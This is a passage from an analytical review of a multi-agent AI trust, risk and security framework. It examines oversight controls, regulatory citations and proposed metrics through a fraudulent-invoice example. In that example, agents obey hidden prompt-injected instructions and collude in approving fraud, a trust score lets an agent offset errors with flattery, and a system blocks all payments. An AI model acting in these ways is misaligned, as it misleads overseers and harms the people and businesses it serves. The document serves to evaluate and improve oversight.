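The rule also makes human approval practical. If the company receives 300 invoices a day and a person spends two minutes on each, approving them all takes ten hours. If only six involve a new account, only six phone calls are needed. The call matters more than the approval, because a person who sees only the planner's summary will find that the invoice matches the record and click "approve", just as the planner did. Raza and colleagues recognise that people become complacent about automated systems, and want organisations to define oversight roles formally. Formal roles make clear who is responsible for the check,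 but that person still needs information that didn't come from the agents.

The pillar's last control is the audit trail, which should link every outside effect, such as a transfer, to whoever proposed it and whoever approved it. Actions with serious consequences should also carry a reviewer's countersignature. The trail needs to distinguish an agent's approval from a person's, because otherwise the fraudulent payment will look as though two independent parties had checked it.

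### The laws and standards behind the pillars

Raza and colleagues match the controls to laws and standards in two long tables and a chart. Most of the matches are sensible, but a company shouldn't copy them into a compliance document without checking, because several references in the preprint are wrong:

- At least one version cites an "Explain" function in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The framework's functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and the September 2025 version names them correctly. Explainability is one of the characteristics of trustworthy AI that the framework describes.
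- A bibliography entry gives the EU's AI Act the number 2024/1244. It is Regulation 2024/1689.
- The September version lists ISO/IEC 24029-1 as a standard for explainability. That document is about assessing the robustness of neural networks, and the same version also uses it, correctly, under robustness.
- For the labelling of AI-generated media, the September version cites Article 52 of the AI Act. This was the number in the 2021 draft. In the adopted Act the duty is in Article 50.

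These mistakes make the review a less reliable guide to legal requirements, but they don't undermine the controls, since a log is useful whichever article requires it.

Raza and colleagues expected most duties for high-risk systems to start in August 2026, which was the timetable when they wrote. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

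These duties may not apply to every company. The articles that the review cites most often, on risk management, logging, human oversight and robustness, bind high-risk systems, and the Act does not list paying suppliers as a high-risk use. The Act's rule that two people must verify a result is narrower still. It covers certain systems that identify people by biometric data, whereas one of the review's tables recommends two-person verification for high-risk cases generally. NIST's framework is voluntary. The invoice company would therefore probably adopt most of these controls because they prevent losses, but the GDPR would still apply to its sole traders' data.

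## The proposed metrics and how the review has been received

One of Raza and colleagues' three research questions was how people evaluate multi-agent systems and where the gaps are. In their evaluation section, they answer it mostly by proposing their own metrics: a trust score, a composite score, the Component Synergy Score (CSS) and Tool Utilization Efficacy (TUE). They don't report a value of any of these for a working system.

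The review also lists more ordinary measures, some of which would be useful straight away. One is calibration, which compares an agent's stated confidence with how often it is right. Suppose the reader agent extracts 100 account numbers. It is 95% confident about 60 of them and gets 57 right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0. It is 80% confident about the other 40 but gets only 24 right, or 60%, so the gap is 0.2. Weighting each gap by its share of the cases gives an expected calibration error of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The company would learn that a person should check the invoice when the agent is 80% confident.

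### A trust score from a book for consultants

In its simplest form, the trust score is

T = (C + R + I) / S.

C stands for credibility, R for reliability, I for intimacy and S for self-orientation, which is how far an adviser puts their own interests ahead of the client's. The formula is the "trust equation" from *The Trusted Advisor*, a 2000 book for consultants by David Maister, Charles Green and Robert Galford. A client can judge an adviser's self-orientation, but it is much less clear what to measure in a language model, and Raza and colleagues don't give a procedure.

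Dividing by S can also rank a clearly worse agent above a better one. An agent with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and a self-orientation of 0.1 gets 2.4 / 0.1 = 24. An agent with 0.5 on all three and a self-orientation of 0.05 gets 1.5 / 0.05 = 30. As S approaches zero, the score grows without limit, even for an agent that is usually wrong.

The September 2025 version of the preprint replaces this formula "to avoid pathological behavior in scoring". The new one is

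T = (w_C C + w_R R + w_I I) / (1 + λS).

C is now accuracy, R is reliability over time and I is "user alignment/rapport", each between 0 and 1. The three weights add up to 1, and λ (lambda) sets how much self-orientation lowers the score. With equal weights and λ = 1, the first agent gets 0.8 / 1.1 = 0.73 and the second gets 0.5 / 1.05 = 0.48, which is the right order. The old ranking returns only if λ is above 30. Raza and colleagues don't recommend a value, but there seems to be little reason to choose one that large.

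The score's components are a larger problem than its arithmetic. Raza and colleagues distinguish trust, a user's willingness to rely on a system, from trustworthiness, which is whether the system behaves safely, fairly and predictably. Rapport at least partly measures trust. With equal weights, an agent can make up for mistakes with flattery, because its score stays the same if its accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.6 while its rapport rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

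The formula also has no term for attacks, although Raza and colleagues list the success rate of test attacks among their measures of trustworthiness. Suppose five of 1,000 invoices contain hidden instructions, and the system follows all five but handles the rest correctly. Its accuracy would be 0.995 even though every attack succeeded.

### One number or four

The composite score is a weighted average of four category scores, for trustworthiness, explainability, user-centred performance and coordination. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the four weights add up to 1.

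With equal weights, a system that scores 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 gets 0.7, the same as a system that scores 0.7 in every category. The first system can barely explain its actions, which might not matter for sorting photos but matters a good deal when a supplier asks what happened to a payment.

Raza and colleagues recognise that an average can hide a weakness, and they prefer to keep the four scores as a list and choose the system with the maximum. But lists of numbers don't always have a maximum. One system is clearly better than another if it scores at least as high in every category and higher in at least one, and neither of these two systems does. Choosing between them still requires someone to decide how much weight to give explainability.

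A company could instead set a minimum for each category, say 0.5, and reject the first system. It could also set higher minimums where a failure would do more harm. That would be closer to the graded certification of aircraft and cars, which Al-Refai and colleagues use as a model for certifying agents.

### Scoring the use of tools

The September 2025 version gives TUE a full definition, with five parts that each run from 0 to 1:

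- selection (Sel): whether the agent calls a tool when it needs one and refrains when it doesn't;
- arguments (Arg): the share of calls with valid parameters;
- execution (Exec): whether calls run without errors or timeouts;
- outcome (Out): whether the subtask that needed the tool came out right;
- efficiency (Eff): a score that falls as the agent uses more time, text or calls.

Selection can use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks need a lookup, and the agent makes 50 lookups, 36 of them on tasks that need one. Its precision is 36/50 = 0.72, and its recall is 36/40 = 0.9. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.8 in this example.

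Raza and colleagues offer two ways to combine the parts. The linear version is a weighted average. The geometric version multiplies the parts and takes a root, so that one very low part pulls down the whole score. With equal weights, it is

TUE = (Sel × Arg × Exec × Out × Eff)^(1/5).

The choice between the linear and geometric versions can change which agent scores higher. A payment agent might call the bank's software almost perfectly but send 90% of payments to the wrong account. If the evaluator accepts any real account number as a valid parameter, the agent's five component scores might be 0.95, 0.98, 0.99, 0.10 and 0.90, which give a linear score of 0.78 and a geometric score of 0.61. An agent with 0.75 on every component scores 0.75 under both versions, so it ranks below the payment agent under the linear version and above it under the geometric version, which is the safer choice for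 payments.

Both versions can favor a fast agent over a more accurate one that takes time to check its work. For example, two agents might have the same scores as before on the first three parts. The first pays immediately, gets 90% of payments right and scores 0.90 for efficiency. The second looks up each account in the bank's records before paying, which raises its outcome score to 0.99 but halves its efficiency to 0.45. With equal weights, the first agent scores 0.94 to the second's 0.87 on the linear version and 0.94 to 0.84 on the geometric one, although it makes ten times as many wrong payments. If the company notices the problem, it can correct it by giving outcomes more weight.

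An optional overhead penalty divides TUE by 1 + λ × OH, where OH measures time, text or calls. Efficiency already covers these, so a slow agent can lose points for them twice. An evaluator can prevent this in the linear version by setting the weight of efficiency to zero, but the geometric version doesn't allow that because it requires every weight to be positive.

Raza and colleagues sensibly recommend always reporting the five parts with confidence intervals. If 45 of 50 test payments go to the right account, the outcome score is 0.90, with a 95% interval of about 0.79 to 0.96. Another system that scores 0.86 on 50 payments may be just as good.

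The outcome score also depends on someone knowing the right answer. Testers know it when they use fake invoices. In daily use, the company might check each payment against its list of known suppliers, but if a fraudster has already changed that list, fraudulent payments will count as successes.

### Scoring how agents work together

CSS is much less developed. In the September 2025 version, it "credits inter-agent actions which enable or improve peers' outcomes", and higher scores are better, but there is no formula. The journal version's abstract describes CSS as capturing "inter-agent enablement", while the preprint's uses the vaguer phrase "quality of inter-agent collaboration".

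An evaluator could apply the description by comparing results with and without one agent's help. Suppose the planner makes the right decision on 60 of 100 test invoices when it sees only the raw text, and on 90 when it also gets the reader agent's extraction. The reader's credit might then be 0.3. But the description doesn't specify whether an agent loses credit for misleading a peer, or how to combine several agents' credits into one score. Two companies could make different choices and publish CSS values that are hardly comparable.

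Al-Refai and colleagues do give a formula for a metric with the same name:

CSS = utilisation × cohesion / (1 + conflict rate).

Utilisation is roughly how fully the system uses its components, and cohesion is how well their work fits together. With a utilisation of 0.8, a cohesion of 0.9 and a conflict rate of 0.2, the score is 0.72 / 1.2 = 0.6.

In the fraudulent invoice example, every agent takes part, their work fits together and none of them objects, so an evaluator could reasonably enter 1, 1 and 0. The result is 1, the highest possible score, for what Raza and colleagues call collusive failure. If the planner starts to question three payments in ten, and nothing else changes, the system becomes safer but its score drops to 1 / 1.3 = 0.77.

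Raza and colleagues' description could avoid this problem because it depends on what happens to the peers' outcomes, but only if "outcomes" means correct decisions and not just completed ones. Some of their other coordination measures have a similar weakness. They count messages and rounds to consensus against a system, yet ChatDev's agents produced more complete programs when they stopped to ask one another for missing details.

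MultiAgentBench, a 2025 benchmark for groups of language-model agents, is a useful comparison because its developers computed a coordination score on real systems. They score task performance separately, so a reader can see when agents coordinate smoothly but still fail. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Akshathala and colleagues (2025) also tested their assessment framework, using agents that manage cloud computing services, and found deviations in behaviour that conventional metrics had missed. This is only one use case, but Raza and colleagues don't offer this kind of evidence for CSS or TUE.

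A simple first test of CSS would be to settle on a formula, compute it for several hundred runs of an agent system, and check whether runs with higher scores more often end in the right result. If they don't, the score measures little more than how smoothly the agents work together.

### Where the names come from

Al-Refai and colleagues credit both CSS and TUE to the Agentic Application Evaluation Framework from RagaAI, which sells tools for testing AI applications. They date the framework's whitepaper to June 2024. If that date is right, the names are a year older than the first version of the review. The review's preprint calls the metrics "novel" and doesn't cite RagaAI.

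Two matching names are unlikely to be a coincidence, but Raza and colleagues may have found them in a secondary source. Their definition of TUE also differs from the one that Al-Refai and colleagues report, which is a weighted sum of tool selection accuracy, usage efficiency and call precision. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, that version gives 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.79.

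The five-part version seems better, mainly because it includes the outcome. An agent that efficiently makes precise calls to the right tool could get full marks on the three-part version even if it paid a fraudster. Raza and colleagues can probably claim credit for a more complete definition of TUE, but not for the idea or the name.

### Citations and uses

In July 2026, the University of Groningen's page for the journal article by Raza and colleagues showed nine citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications. That is a modest start for an article published the same year. The count doesn't show whether the citing papers apply the risk taxonomy or only mention the review in a list of surveys.

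A search of arXiv for the names of the proposed metrics found only the review and a survey by Al-Refai and colleagues, who present formulas for developers to use. They also credit RagaAI, which in effect corrects the claim that the metrics were new. A search of one preprint server can't rule out that a company uses CSS or TUE internally, or that a journal article has computed them.

*26 mas metrics*, a personal web page that summarises measures for multi-agent systems, lists CSS and TUE as coming "From TRiSM". It describes them in words, but gives a formula and a finding for another metric. The mention is brief and leaves out the credit to RagaAI.

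The short NeurIPS 2025 survey *Trust, Risk, and Security in Agentic AI* uses much more of the review's material. It adopts the pillars and threats such as memory poisoning and collusive behaviour, and it calls CSS and TUE "two new metrics". But it restates the framework without testing it, so it brings the review to more readers but adds little evidence for it.

### The limitations the authors name

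Raza and colleagues write that there is no consensus on how to measure whether agents operate safely under TRiSM principles, which makes it hard to compare ways of governing them. Proposing new metrics, as they do, does not by itself create that consensus. A year later, Al-Refai and colleagues found that power systems, robotics and vehicles, high-performance computing and communication networks also lack standardised evaluations of trust.

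A second limitation is that researchers have demonstrated many of the controls mostly in laboratories or on narrow tasks. Raza and colleagues say it is uncertain how these controls would perform in complex, open-ended settings. They also expect attackers to adapt as defences improve, so controls that worked against earlier attacks may not work against new ones.

Raza and colleagues warn that many organisations lack the AI specialists, security experts, ethicists and lawyers that TRiSM needs, and may adopt it only superficially. For example, a small company with three agents and one part-time IT administrator could fill in all the governance tables without having anyone to read the logs.

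Raza and colleagues' main remedy for the measurement problem is an open benchmark, a set of scenarios with built-in threats and ethical dilemmas. Researchers would use it to compare a system under TRiSM controls with one that lacks them. For the invoice company, this could mean running 1,000 test invoices, 50 of them fraudulent, through both systems. Raza and colleagues suggest counting prevented failures. Researchers should also count delayed honest payments, because a system that blocks every transfer would prevent all 50 frauds but also stop the 950 honest payments.
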